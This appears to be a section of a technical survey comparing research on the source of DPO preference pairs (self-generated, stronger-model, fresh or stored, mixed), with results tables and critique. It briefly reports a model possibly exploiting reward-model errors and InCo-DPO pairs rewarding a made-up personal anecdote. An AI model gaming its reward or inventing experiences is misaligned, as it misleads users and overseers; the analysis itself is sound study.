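Zhang, Basirat and Elliott conclude that "on-policy provenance, not data quality, drives the gap". Their design can't rule out data quality, because aya's pairs differ from EuroLLM's in more than their source. The reward model gave aya's responses lower scores in every language. Pairs from a lower-scoring model can still be useful, since work on delta learning suggests that the difference in quality between two responses matters more than how good either one is. But that difference may also have been smaller in aya's pairs, because they sampled aya's responses at a temperature of 0.1 and EuroLLM's at 0.7.

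Temperature controls how often a model departs from its most likely next token. If one token is twice as likely as another, sampling at 0.7 makes the odds about 2.7 to 1, and sampling at 0.1 makes them 1,024 to 1. Many of aya's 64 responses to a prompt were therefore probably almost the same, and a response scoring two standard deviations below the average would not score much lower than the best one.

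Aya's own results point the same way. When aya-3B trained on its own pairs, its average EuroEval score rose by only 0.04 in the separate runs and 0.07 in the joint one. EuroLLM gained more than that from aya's pairs, although they were foreign to it. If these pairs did little on EuroEval even for the model that wrote them, their source is unlikely to be the whole reason they did little for EuroLLM. (Aya may have had less to gain on these tests. In open-ended writing, one judge model preferred the trained aya to the original in all seven languages, with win rates from 55.5% to 66.3%. EuroLLM's own pairs also did well there, but the swap experiment covered only EuroEval.)

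The choice of generator mattered far more with SFT than with DPO. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott also ran SFT on the highest-scoring response to each prompt. In the joint setting, EuroLLM's average score barely changed when it was trained on its own best responses, but fell by 6.8 points when it was trained on aya's. With DPO, the difference between using EuroLLM's responses and aya's was 0.2 points. SFT trains the model to reproduce everything in a response, including the weaker model's mistakes, whereas DPO mostly uses the difference between two responses that are likely to share many of those mistakes. The SFT runs also used a learning rate 40 times higher, so they changed the model more regardless of which responses it saw.

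### Stronger models as the outside source

When the outside generator is stronger than the trained model, the test has the opposite bias, because any advantage in quality belongs to the outside model's pairs. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) trained two small Llama chat models on 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, with responses from the trained model itself, Gemma-2-9B or Mistral-7B. Each generator wrote five responses per prompt, and the same reward model picked the best and the worst. In another set, Gemma and Mistral each wrote one response, and the reward model chose between them.

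Both benchmarks in the table measure how often a judge model preferred the trained model's response to one from an older version of GPT-4. The AlpacaEval figures include a correction for response length.

| Who wrote the pairs | LLaMA-2-7B, AlpacaEval | LLaMA-2-7B, Arena-Hard | LLaMA-3.2-1B, AlpacaEval | LLaMA-3.2-1B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before DPO) | 12.6 | 8.9 | 14.2 | 10.9 |
| The trained model | 22.4 | 16.7 | 22.8 | 18.9 |
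| Gemma-2-9B | 15.9 | 11.6 | 24.6 | 15.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 15.5 | 10.4 | 19.4 | 16.0 |
| Gemma and Mistral, one response each | 14.1 | 10.6 | 20.0 | 13.6 |

Training LLaMA-2-7B on its own pairs raised its AlpacaEval score by almost 10 points, about three times as much as training it on Gemma's, even though Gemma is the much better model. This is better evidence for self-generated pairs than the EuroLLM swap, because lower quality can't easily explain why Gemma's pairs helped less. LLaMA-3.2-1B had mixed results, scoring higher on AlpacaEval with Gemma's pairs and higher on Arena-Hard with its own.

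The generators also differed in quality delta, the average gap in reward between the chosen and the rejected response. It was 0.028 for LLaMA-2's own pairs, 0.042 for LLaMA-3.2's, 0.017 for Gemma's and 0.021 for Mistral's. The larger gaps in the two Llama models' own pairs might account for some of their advantage. They can't account for all of it, because the gap in LLaMA-3.2's own pairs was about two and a half times that in Gemma's, yet LLaMA-3.2's pairs did slightly worse on AlpacaEval.

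Huang and Goyal suggest that the useful contrast has to be large relative to everything else that differs between the two responses. Their measure, the distance-calibrated reward margin, is

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

where *r*_Δ is the gap in reward, *e*_Δ is the number of token edits that would turn one response into the other, and *p*_Δ is the gap between their log-probabilities under the reference model. Across their training sets, the measure had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap alone and −0.55 for the log-probability gap alone.

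The log-probability gap is also consistent with the exception. It averaged 32 for LLaMA-2's own pairs and 92 for Gemma's, but 120 for LLaMA-3.2's own pairs and 85 for Gemma's. It is less clear why the gap should matter, since DPO gives every pair the same weight at the start of training. A large gap may simply reflect differences in length or style between the responses.

Huang and Goyal kept each generator's responses but selected pairs with a high DCRM, and LLaMA-3.2 improved with all three sources they tried, including its own responses. Some of the generator's apparent effect may therefore come from how researchers select pairs.

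The set with two generators tests whether both responses in a pair should come from the same model. Huang and Goyal conclude that they should, but the comparison favours the single-generator sets, where the reward model could pick the best and worst of five responses. On AlpacaEval, the two-generator pairs still did about as well as Mistral's. Changing the labels made a bigger difference. When a rule always labelled Gemma's response the winner, LLaMA-3.2's AlpacaEval score dropped from 20.0 to 10.3, below its score before preference training, even though the responses were the same.

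### Replacing half of a pair

An earlier experiment, in *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024), varied the source of the chosen and rejected responses separately. It used Baichuan2-33B, a Chinese–English model, and problems from MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and GPT-4, given the correct solution, picked the best as the chosen response and the worst as the rejected one. For responses from other sources, the experiment used the dataset's own worked solution as the chosen response and an attempt by a 7B Qwen model as the rejected one. Combining the two sources of chosen responses with the two sources of rejected responses gave four sets, and the fully self-generated set had 5,826 pairs.

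The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4 awarded full marks, on MATH and on SuperCLUE-Math, a test set from outside the training data.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | 33B, MATH | 33B, SuperCLUE | 13B, MATH | 13B, SuperCLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before DPO) | (before DPO) | 25.7 | 79.5 | 6.0 | 46.3 |
| Baichuan2-33B | Baichuan2-33B | 29.9 | 80.2 | 7.9 | 52.8 |
| Dataset solution | Baichuan2-33B | 29.2 | 72.2 | 4.8 | 47.9 |
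| Baichuan2-33B | Qwen 7B | 28.2 | 74.8 | 4.3 | 41.2 |
| Dataset solution | Qwen 7B | 28.6 | 80.2 | 3.2 | 39.5 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that mixing in any off-policy data weakens DPO. The 33B results support this less clearly. All four sets of pairs improved the MATH score, and the differences among them are within about one standard error, or slightly more, on a test of 2,000 problems. On SuperCLUE, the entirely off-policy pairs tied with the self-generated ones, and only the mixed-source pairs lowered the score, by 5 to 7 points. For this model, the drop seems to come from combining two sources in one pair.

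Every kind of foreign response hurt the 13B model on MATH, but the pairs that helped it weren't its own either. Yan and colleagues used the stronger 33B model's responses for both models because the 13B model couldn't write enough good solutions. They argue that this comes close to on-policy data, since the two models learned from the same text. By their measurements, the 13B model gave the tokens in these responses a typical probability of about 0.40, compared with about 0.19 for the dataset's solutions. The 33B model gave the tokens in its own responses a typical probability of 0.70. The 33B model's responses might have helped the 13B model more than its own weaker solutions would have, but nobody ran that comparison.

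*3D-Properties* attributes training failures to rejected responses becoming unlikely too fast. The fall was indeed slowest for self-generated pairs. In the 33B model, the average log-probability per token of their rejected responses dropped by only 0.004. It dropped by 0.073 when dataset solutions were paired with the model's own responses, and by 0.078 when they were paired with Qwen's. Because these two drops are so similar, the speed of the fall can't explain why the model lost 7 points on SuperCLUE with the first set of pairs and none with the second.

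The log-probabilities of the chosen responses also don't fit a simple account of likelihood displacement. They fell only with the fully self-generated pairs, which gave the best results overall, and rose with the other three sets. Tajwar and colleagues observed a similar contrast. DPO made both responses less likely when Pythia-1.4B trained on pairs it had generated, but it made the chosen responses more likely when Mistral-7B trained on UltraFeedback, whose responses come from many models. They attribute the difference partly to how distinct the two responses in a pair are and partly to the size of the trained model. A drop in the likelihood of the chosen responses is therefore not enough to show that the pairs are bad.

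Chat models are often trained on larger mixtures of data. Pan and colleagues describe a compromise in which developers generate one batch of responses from the model before training and add it to an existing off-policy dataset. The Tülu 3 developers tested such an addition by comparing preference data that included responses from their own SFT checkpoint with data written entirely by other models. Including the checkpoint's responses gave better average results after DPO. Adding a source also changes the mix of response quality and the number of pairs whose responses come from different sources, so the test supports the recipe but doesn't show why it works. InCo-DPO and SimpleMix are later methods built around mixtures of this kind.

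### Old and fresh samples from the same model

The responses can also come from an earlier or later version of the model being trained. Two studies from 2024 varied which version wrote the responses and did not compare other model families.

Tajwar and colleagues controlled how out of date the samples were. In one series, the model wrote a batch of between 64 and 256 responses and then learned from them 64 at a time. With the largest batch, the weights that wrote the responses were three updates old by the time the model learned from the last 64. Tajwar and colleagues based the reward on response length so that they knew it exactly. When the goal was the shortest possible response, which the starting model seldom wrote, the model learned faster from small, fresh batches. Batch size made almost no difference when the goal was the average length in the data, about 200 tokens.

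With DPO, too, fresh pairs labelled by a reward model beat stored ones only when the goal was far from the model's usual behaviour. Reusing samples did less harm than might be expected. PPO did about as well with eight updates on each batch as with one, perhaps because it ignores responses the model has moved too far away from.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, isolated the effect of freshness more completely. They used IPO, a method similar to DPO that pushes the gap between the two log ratios towards a fixed target. They also used an 11B preference model in place of people to label the original data and judge the results. The offline method trained a 770M model directly on the labelled pairs. The online method first trained a smaller preference model on the same pairs, then used it to label fresh responses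 from the model in training. The online method reached a higher peak win rate on all four tasks (summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat).

Tang and colleagues tested whether the online method's advantage came from seeing a wider range of responses. They saved every pair from an online run, about 128,000, and trained a new copy of the starting model on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run. When the same pairs were shuffled, with their labels unchanged, most of the advantage over ordinary offline training disappeared. The exception was the general chat task, where the shuffled data came close to the online result. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the samples don't have to come from exactly the current weights.

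Coverage, as defined in the previous section, can't explain this result on its own, because the two runs contain the same pairs. They differ in whether the model trains on each pair at a time when it might have written it. The effect also depends on the loss and on model size. With a loss that only imitates the better response, shuffling barely hurt performance. With IPO, the gap between shuffled and online training narrowed on two of three tasks as the trained model grew from 770M to 11B parameters. Most developers now train models with at least 11B parameters.

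Tang and colleagues found that offline training still worked poorly with better responses. They took the final model from an online run, which had a very high win rate, and had it write both responses in every pair, but the starting model barely improved when trained on these pairs. Two responses from a model that good may be too similar to teach much, so they also paired the final model's responses with those of a version from 800 steps into training. This made no clear difference. Pairs helped more when the starting model had written at least one of the two responses.

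The original dataset was also hard to beat, which makes sense because the starting model had already learned to imitate both responses in its pairs. The final model was derived directly from the starting model, but that wasn't enough to make its responses useful, because they needed to be close to what the starting model would write.

The offline models became better at telling good responses from bad in the dataset, reaching 60% to 70% accuracy, yet they wrote worse responses than the online models, whose accuracy on the same pairs was no better than chance. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) points out that there is no theorem for how much a fall in the DPO loss will raise the expected reward.

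Fresh self-generated pairs don't always work better than stored ones. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott compared the two on the Danish tests. EuroLLM gained about 0.6 points with stored pairs but stayed within 0.2 points of its starting score with fresh ones. They suspect that the model learned to exploit errors in the reward model, which scores its new responses throughout training. The fresh version also used 16 responses per prompt instead of 64, and they describe the result as only suggestive.

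### When the pairs train a reward model

In reinforcement learning, the responses in the preference pairs affect the trained model only through the reward model's scores. Their source still matters, because a reward model trained on one kind of text may score another kind inaccurately.

Tang and colleagues' online method worked this way, but used a preference model that compares two responses instead of a reward model that scores one. As the trained model moved away from the original data, the preference model agreed less and less often with the 11B judge. The trained model's win rate rose at first and later fell, which is consistent with the preference model's labels becoming less accurate. Even so, the preference model remained more accurate on the new responses than the offline models were when used as classifiers. The same pairs therefore seem to generalize better to new responses when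 they train a separate preference model than when they are used in an offline loss.

Tajwar and colleagues deliberately mismatched the preference pairs and the policy by cutting 95% of the responses in the preference data to much shorter lengths and leaving the other 5% as ordinary samples from the SFT model. A reward model trained on this skewed data still guided PPO towards short responses, and fresher samples helped more than with the unskewed data. Length is about the easiest quality for a reward model to learn, so one trained to judge accuracy or tact might not transfer as well.

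Yan and colleagues trained Baichuan2-33B twice on the same mixture of Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback pairs, once as a reward model and once with DPO. The reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs improved steadily, while the DPO model's fluctuated. This suggests that reward modelling works better than DPO on pairs from many sources, although Yan and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with self-generated pairs.

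The reward model's base model can also matter. RewardBench 2, a 2025 paper introducing a benchmark for reward models, ran PPO with a range of reward models and found that one built on a different base model from the policy could score well on the benchmark and still train the policy poorly. This finding doesn't show which model should write the preference pairs, but it is relevant to the online runs with EuroLLM, whose reward model came from the Qwen family. The same reward model worked well enough for labelling stored pairs, where the policy could not adapt to the reward model's mistakes.

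None of these experiments ran a direct test, which would require training two reward models from the same base, one on pairs of the policy's own responses and one on pairs of another model's, and using each in an otherwise identical PPO run.

### Separating the possible causes

Freshness is the easiest property to isolate, because researchers can present the same pairs and labels in a different order. Provenance and quality are harder to separate, since a different generator almost always writes better or worse responses. EuroLLM trained on both its own pairs and aya's, but aya trained only on its own. Training aya on EuroLLM's pairs as well would help separate the two properties, because aya should learn less from them than from its own pairs if provenance matters most, and more if quality does.

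Researchers could also match the pairs before training by keeping only prompts for which the two generators' chosen responses have similar rewards and their rejected responses do too. This would equalise both the overall quality and the quality delta between chosen and rejected responses, as far as the reward model can measure them. The generators could still differ in diversity, meaning how much a generator's responses to one prompt vary. Researchers would also have to measure diversity, because some models have much more concentrated next-token distributions than others, so sampling at the same temperature doesn't guarantee the same diversity.

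Which model wrote a response may be too crude a category. The 13B Baichuan model improved when trained on a sibling's responses, while Tang and colleagues' starting model gained little from those of its own descendant. Both cases can be compared by the average log-probability per token that the trained model gives a response, which Yan and colleagues recorded. An experimenter could use responses from several generators, vary that number while holding the rewards fixed, and test whether the generator's identity still predicts anything.

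## Cases where another model's responses train better, and ways of mixing sources

A model that trains on its own responses can only learn from what it already writes, however well the labeller chooses between them. Zhao and colleagues make this point about online preference training in general, which they see as reshaping a model's behaviour more than extending it. A weak model's best response to a prompt may still be poor, so pairs from a stronger model might be more useful, even though the weak model would seldom write such responses itself.

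Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InCo-DPO*, found such a case in a Mistral-7B model that had been through SFT but no preference training. They sampled five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt from this model and five from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which is ten times its size. The same reward model then picked the best and worst of each five. DPO on Qwen's pairs gave a clearly higher AlpacaEval score than DPO on Mistral's own. (The EuroLLM experiment of Zhang, Basirat and Elliott couldn't have found this, because its outside model was the weaker one.)

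They repeated the comparison with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, whose developers had already trained them well beyond SFT. Both scored higher when trained on their own pairs. The last row of the table gives results for a hybrid method, described below.

| Who wrote the responses | Llama-3, mean reward | Llama-3, AlpacaEval | Llama-3, Arena-Hard | Gemma-2, mean reward | Gemma-2, AlpacaEval | Gemma-2, Arena-Hard |
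|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before DPO) | – | 22.6 | 21.2 | – | 47.9 | 41.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.151 | 46.9 | 35.1 | 0.151 | 65.8 | 54.6 |
| The trained model | 0.144 | 48.1 | 35.2 | 0.147 | 68.4 | 56.8 |
| Qwen's first few tokens, then the trained model | 0.146 | 50.6 | 37.9 | 0.150 | 71.9 | 60.8 |

The two sources are effectively tied for Llama-3, since AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts and a 1.2-point gap could easily be chance. Gemma's advantage from training on its own pairs is clearer, but its size depends on the prompts and the outside model. With prompts from two other datasets, the AlpacaEval gaps were 3.7 and 0.3 points. When the outside model was Athene-70B instead of Qwen, Gemma scored 57.2, 11 points below the result with its own pairs. The smaller Gemma-2-2B did about equally well with its own pairs (50.4) and Qwen's (50.7).

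Wang, Li and colleagues think Mistral could learn from Qwen's responses because it had received little training after SFT, which made it less sensitive to distribution shift (the mismatch between the responses in the data and those the model would write). They didn't measure that sensitivity. It is just as possible that Mistral had the most to gain from better responses, since Qwen's scored far higher than its own.

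Training on self-generated pairs can also make a model worse if the labels are poor. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) had a Qwen model that handles images write 32 responses to each question about diagrams, charts and other pictures. When they built pairs from these responses by checking only the outcome, DPO lowered the model's average test score from 81.1 to 75.8. When a judge model scored the responses against a checklist written for each question, DPO raised the average from 81.1 to 82.7.

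### Borrowing the start of a response

The hybrid method in the table, InCo-DPO, aims for responses that score nearly as well as Qwen's but that the trained model could plausibly have written. To measure the second property, Wang, Li and colleagues use a consistency weight:

$$w = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{p_t(y_t)}{\sum_{v} p_t(v)^2}\right)^{1/n}$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the response, *y_t* is the token at position *t*, and *p_t*(*v*) is the probability the trained model gives to token *v* at that position, given the preceding text. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The denominator is the average probability of a token sampled from the model at that position, so the fraction compares the actual token with a typical choice. If the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the denominator is 0.68 and the tokens score 1.18 and 0.29. A long response that used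 them in those proportions would have a weight of about 0.89. The average weight was 1.01 for Llama-3's own responses and 0.91 for Gemma's, while Qwen's responses averaged 0.60 under Llama-3 and 0.54 under Gemma.

The method has three steps:

1. Qwen writes the first 2, 4 or 8 tokens of a response.
2. The trained model continues from there to the end, at a slightly lower temperature than usual (0.6 instead of 0.8), which favours its more likely tokens.
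3. After five such responses, the reward model picks the best and the worst as the pair.

With four borrowed tokens, the mean reward of Gemma's responses rose from 0.147 to 0.150, close to Qwen's 0.151, while the consistency weight fell only from 0.91 to 0.90. Longer openings raised the reward further, up to about 50 tokens, but most of the gain came from the first ten. Llama-3 benefited less, as eight borrowed tokens lowered the weight from 1.01 to 0.89 and closed less than a third of the gap in reward. Both models still scored 2.5 to 4 points higher than they did with self-generated pairs. Gemma also scored higher when its continuations used the usual temperature, so the lower temperature isn't the cause. Tuning may explain part of the improvement, because Wang, Li and colleagues searched for the best learning rate and prefix length for their method but took the settings for self-generated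 pairs from earlier work.

Four tokens can have a large effect because they often determine what kind of answer follows. One prompt asks for a specific event "where you made a significant and positive impact on someone's life". The trained model answered that it is a language model without personal experiences, which the reward model scored at 0.08. Given Qwen's opening, "A few years ago", the same model made up a job as a volunteer tutor and a girl called Sarah who struggled with fractions, which scored 0.23. The second answer is better by the reward model's scores, but DPO on this pair teaches the model to claim personal experiences it hasn't had.

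The consistency weight also overstates how close these responses are to the model's own. Because it averages over tokens, four very unlikely tokens at the start of a 300-token response barely change it. If each scored 0.01 where a typical token scores 1, the whole response would be 100 million times less likely, but its weight would fall by only 6%. *MOER* (2026) presents a method for giving a model expert-written openings during reinforcement learning. It treats even the model's own continuation as off-policy, since the model wouldn't have reached that point from the prompt alone, and trains those tokens with a separate, gentler loss. InCo-DPO instead applies the ordinary DPO loss to the whole response.

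Two other ways of using Qwen's responses worked less well with DPO. In one, Gemma rewrote each of Qwen's responses in its own words. This kept the high reward of 0.151 but gave a consistency weight of only 0.68, and the resulting model did no better than with self-generated pairs. In the other, every chosen response came from Qwen and every rejected one from the trained model, and pairs in which the trained model's response scored higher were dropped. This did worse than self-generated pairs. Wang, Li and colleagues suspect that always choosing Qwen's response distorts the preferences, because the trained model sometimes writes the better response and the data excludes those cases.

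### Two stages of training

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) give a more general account of when each source works in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*. They trained five models in two rounds of DPO. Each round used either stored UltraFeedback pairs or pairs the current model had just written. PairRM, a small preference model, labelled both kinds. The table gives AlpacaEval scores. "Zephyr" is another Mistral-7B model trained only with SFT, so it is close to the Mistral model above.

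| First round | Second round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 (2.7B) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| UltraFeedback | none | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| Own pairs | none | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| UltraFeedback | Own pairs | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 | 7.7 | 2.0 |
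| Own pairs | UltraFeedback | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| Own pairs | Own pairs | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 2.2 |

Llama-3 always gained more from its own pairs, and the three weakest models always did better with UltraFeedback. For Zephyr, the better source changed after the first round. It first gained 12.7 points from UltraFeedback and 5.6 from its own pairs. After a round of UltraFeedback, its own pairs added another 12.5 points, while more UltraFeedback added 3.0.

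Sun and colleagues conclude that training has two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, the model is poor at predicting which responses people like and rarely writes good ones, so it needs varied examples from other sources. In the later "preference fine-tuning" stage, it can already write good responses, and high-quality data helps most.

The researchers also trained Zephyr on pairs from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to separate the effects of variety and quality from the effect of who wrote the data. These pairs all come from a single model other than Zephyr, and GPT-4 rated a random Llama response above UltraFeedback's chosen response 59% of the time. Training the original Zephyr on the Llama pairs added only 5.4 points, much less than training it on UltraFeedback. But after one round of UltraFeedback, the Llama pairs added 8.6 points, much more than a second round of UltraFeedback did.

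The reversal is real, but the second round on UltraFeedback apparently reused the same stored pairs, and that alone could explain why it added so little. At that point, a model may benefit more from new pairs than from better ones. Zephyr gained 8.5 points from UltraFeedback when its first round had used its own pairs. Llama-3 shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. It gained 3.1 points from UltraFeedback in the first round, 2.3 after a round on its own pairs, and 0.1 after a round on UltraFeedback.

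Sun and colleagues' measure of variety is also rather narrow. It is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two responses in a pair, tracked during training. That difference grows with any gap in length or style between the responses, and it doesn't measure how much responses vary across the dataset.

#### Finding the boundary

Sun and colleagues propose a test to find a model's stage before training. Without one, the only way to find the stage would be to train the model on both kinds of data and see which worked better, so the stages would only redescribe the results. For each of 2,000 prompts, the current model writes two responses, and PairRM compares each of them with each of the two UltraFeedback responses. The model's boundary score is the share of these comparisons it wins. A model that scores below one half is in the first stage and should train on UltraFeedback, while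 one that scores above one half should train on its own pairs. The formula they print gives the share won by UltraFeedback, which would reverse the rule, but their procedure and results only make sense with the model's own share. The test takes about 3% as much compute as one pass of DPO training.

They derive the test from an ideal text distribution, in which a response is more likely the more people prefer it. The better data source is the one that more closely approximates this ideal. To make this countable, they assume that each source ranks all of its own responses above all of the other's. The theory then reduces to a vote on which source writes better responses.

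| Before the next round | Llama-3 | Zephyr | Phi-2 | Qwen2.5 | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO yet | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| After UltraFeedback | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| After own pairs | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.24 |

These scores point to the better source in 14 of 15 cases. The exception is Zephyr after a round on its own pairs, where a score of 0.58 favours another round on them but UltraFeedback gave a result 3 points higher. However, a simple rule of using own pairs for Llama-3 and UltraFeedback for everything else would also get 14 right, and four of the scores' correct calls rest on differences of less than a point. The best evidence for the test is that it correctly favoured Zephyr's own pairs after training on UltraFeedback, which the simple rule gets wrong.

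With a different preference loss, SLiC-HF, the pattern mostly held, but the test was badly wrong in one case. After a round of training on UltraFeedback, Llama-3 had a boundary score of 0.66, which under the test favors training next on pairs it had generated itself. Training on those pairs cut its AlpacaEval score from 28.9 to 12.7, while another round of UltraFeedback left it at 28.2.

The boundary score seems to fit results from other studies less well. If the better source is the one whose responses win more comparisons, Gemma-2-9B should have learned more from Qwen2.5-72B's responses, which had the higher reward, than from its own, but it learned less. In Huang and Goyal's experiments, LLaMA-2-7B should have learned more from Gemma's pairs than from its own, and it didn't. These studies used other reward models, so PairRM might have ranked the responses differently, but it probably wouldn't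 have ranked LLaMA-2-7B's above Gemma's. The boundary score has some predictive value within one set-up and for one large pool of outside responses, but it doesn't account for the possibility that better responses are harder for a model to learn from when another model wrote them.

Zephyr's own second round shows the same gap in the account. After UltraFeedback, it gained 12.5 points from its own pairs and 8.6 from those of Llama-3, which was the stronger model. (Without AlpacaEval's correction for length, the two results are equal, at about 37%.)

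### How much the chosen response matters

Pan and colleagues emphasize the quality of the chosen response. They started from Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint and used a reward model to rank five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. When they always used the worst response as the rejected one, the AlpacaEval score rose from 25.8 to 26.7, 30.9 and 36.5 as the chosen response improved from second-worst to best. Changing the rejected response had less effect: with the best response always chosen, the score fell only from 36.5 to 33.6 as the rejected one went from worst to second-best. They found the same pattern with a smaller dataset. Improving the chosen response usually also widens the quality gap between the two responses, but the effect remained when they held that gap roughly constant.

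The responses came from many models, so moving up a level can also change which models wrote the chosen responses. The result is still useful to a developer choosing a source, because with this SFT model, the source of the chosen responses mattered much more than the source of the rejected ones.

Pan and colleagues support this with a formula for the model that minimises the DPO loss. If π_w and π_l are the distributions that the chosen and rejected responses come from, independently of each other, the optimum is

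$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

DPO thus makes a response more likely if it appears more often among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. When β is 1 and the reference model wrote the rejected responses, π_l and π_ref cancel and the trained model copies π_w. They infer from this that a model is unlikely to end up much better than the chosen responses it was trained on.

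That inference doesn't follow from the formula at the usual values of β. Suppose a prompt has one good and one bad response, the reference model produces each half the time, and the rejected responses come from the reference model. If 60% of the chosen responses are good, the ratio of chosen to rejected is 1.2 for the good response and 0.8 for the bad one. With β at 0.1, the formula raises both ratios to the tenth power, and the ideal model gives the good response 98% of the time. This is much higher than the 60% in the chosen data because the model learns from the difference between the chosen and rejected responses. The formula depends equally on both, so the asymmetry in the experiments must come from how real training departs from the formula, or from which responses the researchers varied.

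#### Online DPO as imitation

A second argument concerns a common kind of mixed-source data, in which a person or stronger model writes the chosen responses in advance and the trained model supplies fresh rejected ones throughout training. Early on, or whenever β times the margin is small, the DPO weight is close to β/2 for every pair and the average gradient is approximately

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{y_l\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]\Big)$$

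The second average is exactly zero because averaging the gradient of log π over the model's own samples gives the gradient of the sum of all its probabilities, and that sum is always 1. The downward pushes on different samples cancel, leaving the gradient of SFT on the chosen responses. The next term in the approximation acts as a KL penalty that keeps the model close to the reference model.

Training results were consistent with this. Training on UltraFeedback raised the AlpacaEval score from 12.7 to 37.6 with online DPO and to 35.8 with plain SFT on the same chosen responses. On the smaller dataset the scores were 19.0 and 18.7, and on four other benchmarks the two methods never differed by more than a point. The approximation gets worse as the margin grows. With β at 0.1 and a margin of 20, the weight on a pair is 0.12β instead of 0.5β, so pairs the model already separates well count for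 less than they would in SFT. The cancellation also requires fresh samples, because rejected responses from an old checkpoint or another model don't average out, and their downward push can cause the squeezing described earlier.

This may explain why mixed-source pairs worked for Pan and colleagues but not for Wang, Li and colleagues. If such training amounts to imitating the stronger model, it should help a model that has only had SFT, which still has a lot to learn from good examples. Gemma-2-9B-it has already been trained extensively, and imitating Qwen could undo some of that training. However, the InCo-DPO pairs were not refreshed during training, so the argument applies to them only roughly. Nobody has run both models through the same experiment.

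### Adding self-generated responses to a stored dataset

Most developers already have a stored dataset and can generate some responses of their own. Pan and colleagues tested how much a small number would help by mixing in rejected responses from the trained model at a rate of 10% or 20%.

| Chosen responses | On-policy share | AlpacaEval | GSM8K (school maths) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
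| High quality | 0% | 34.5 | 80.8 | 58.6 |
| High quality | 10% | 39.4 | 82.2 | 56.7 |
| High quality | 20% | 39.2 | 81.9 | 56.4 |
| Low quality | 0% | 25.8 | 79.3 | 56.1 |
| Low quality | 10% | 27.7 | 80.0 | 56.2 |
| Low quality | 20% | 27.4 | 79.6 | 56.2 |

A 10% share raised the AlpacaEval score by nearly 5 points when the chosen responses were good, and doubling the share added nothing. When the chosen responses were poor, the gain was under 2 points. The mixture with good chosen responses also scored about 2 points lower on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Pan and colleagues don't discuss this drop.

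In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) mixed a model's own preference pairs with pairs from other models, up to equal parts. They first tested whether the two sources help with different tasks. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on either its own pairs or UltraFeedback's, used the same reward model to label both, and compared AlpacaEval results by prompt type. The model trained on its own pairs scored 5.7 points higher than the other on maths and 7.0 higher on coding, but 2.9 lower on creative writing and 3.3 lower on personal recommendations. Response length did not explain the difference.

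They describe this as a split between tasks with a checkable answer and open-ended ones. One reason might be that a pool of models offers many good ways to write a story, while for a maths problem the useful comparison is between a right answer and the mistakes the model being trained makes. But the maths and coding scores come from a judge model's preferences, and nobody checked the answers. Each category also contains only a fraction of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, so a difference of 3 points is weak evidence. The maths results do agree with Yan and colleagues' experiments, where self-generated pairs gave the best scores on MATH.

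Li and Khashabi's mixing method, SimpleMix, takes half the training pairs from the model and half from the stored dataset, then runs ordinary DPO on the combined set. The total number of pairs is the same as in the other runs. They compared SimpleMix with two more elaborate hybrids, HyPO (discussed earlier) and DPO-Mix-P, which samples responses from blends of the current model and the SFT model. The scores are for AlpacaEval.

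| Training data or method | Tülu 3 SFT, UltraFeedback | Tülu 3 SFT, HelpSteer2 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before DPO) | 8.5 | 8.5 | 24.4 | 24.4 |
| Stored pairs | 14.2 | 14.7 | 27.9 | 24.8 |
| Own pairs | 15.2 | 15.3 | 27.3 | 25.1 |
| HyPO | 18.1 | 18.2 | 27.9 | 27.2 |
| DPO-Mix-P | 17.3 | 17.8 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| SimpleMix | 20.6 | 21.1 | 29.4 | 29.1 |

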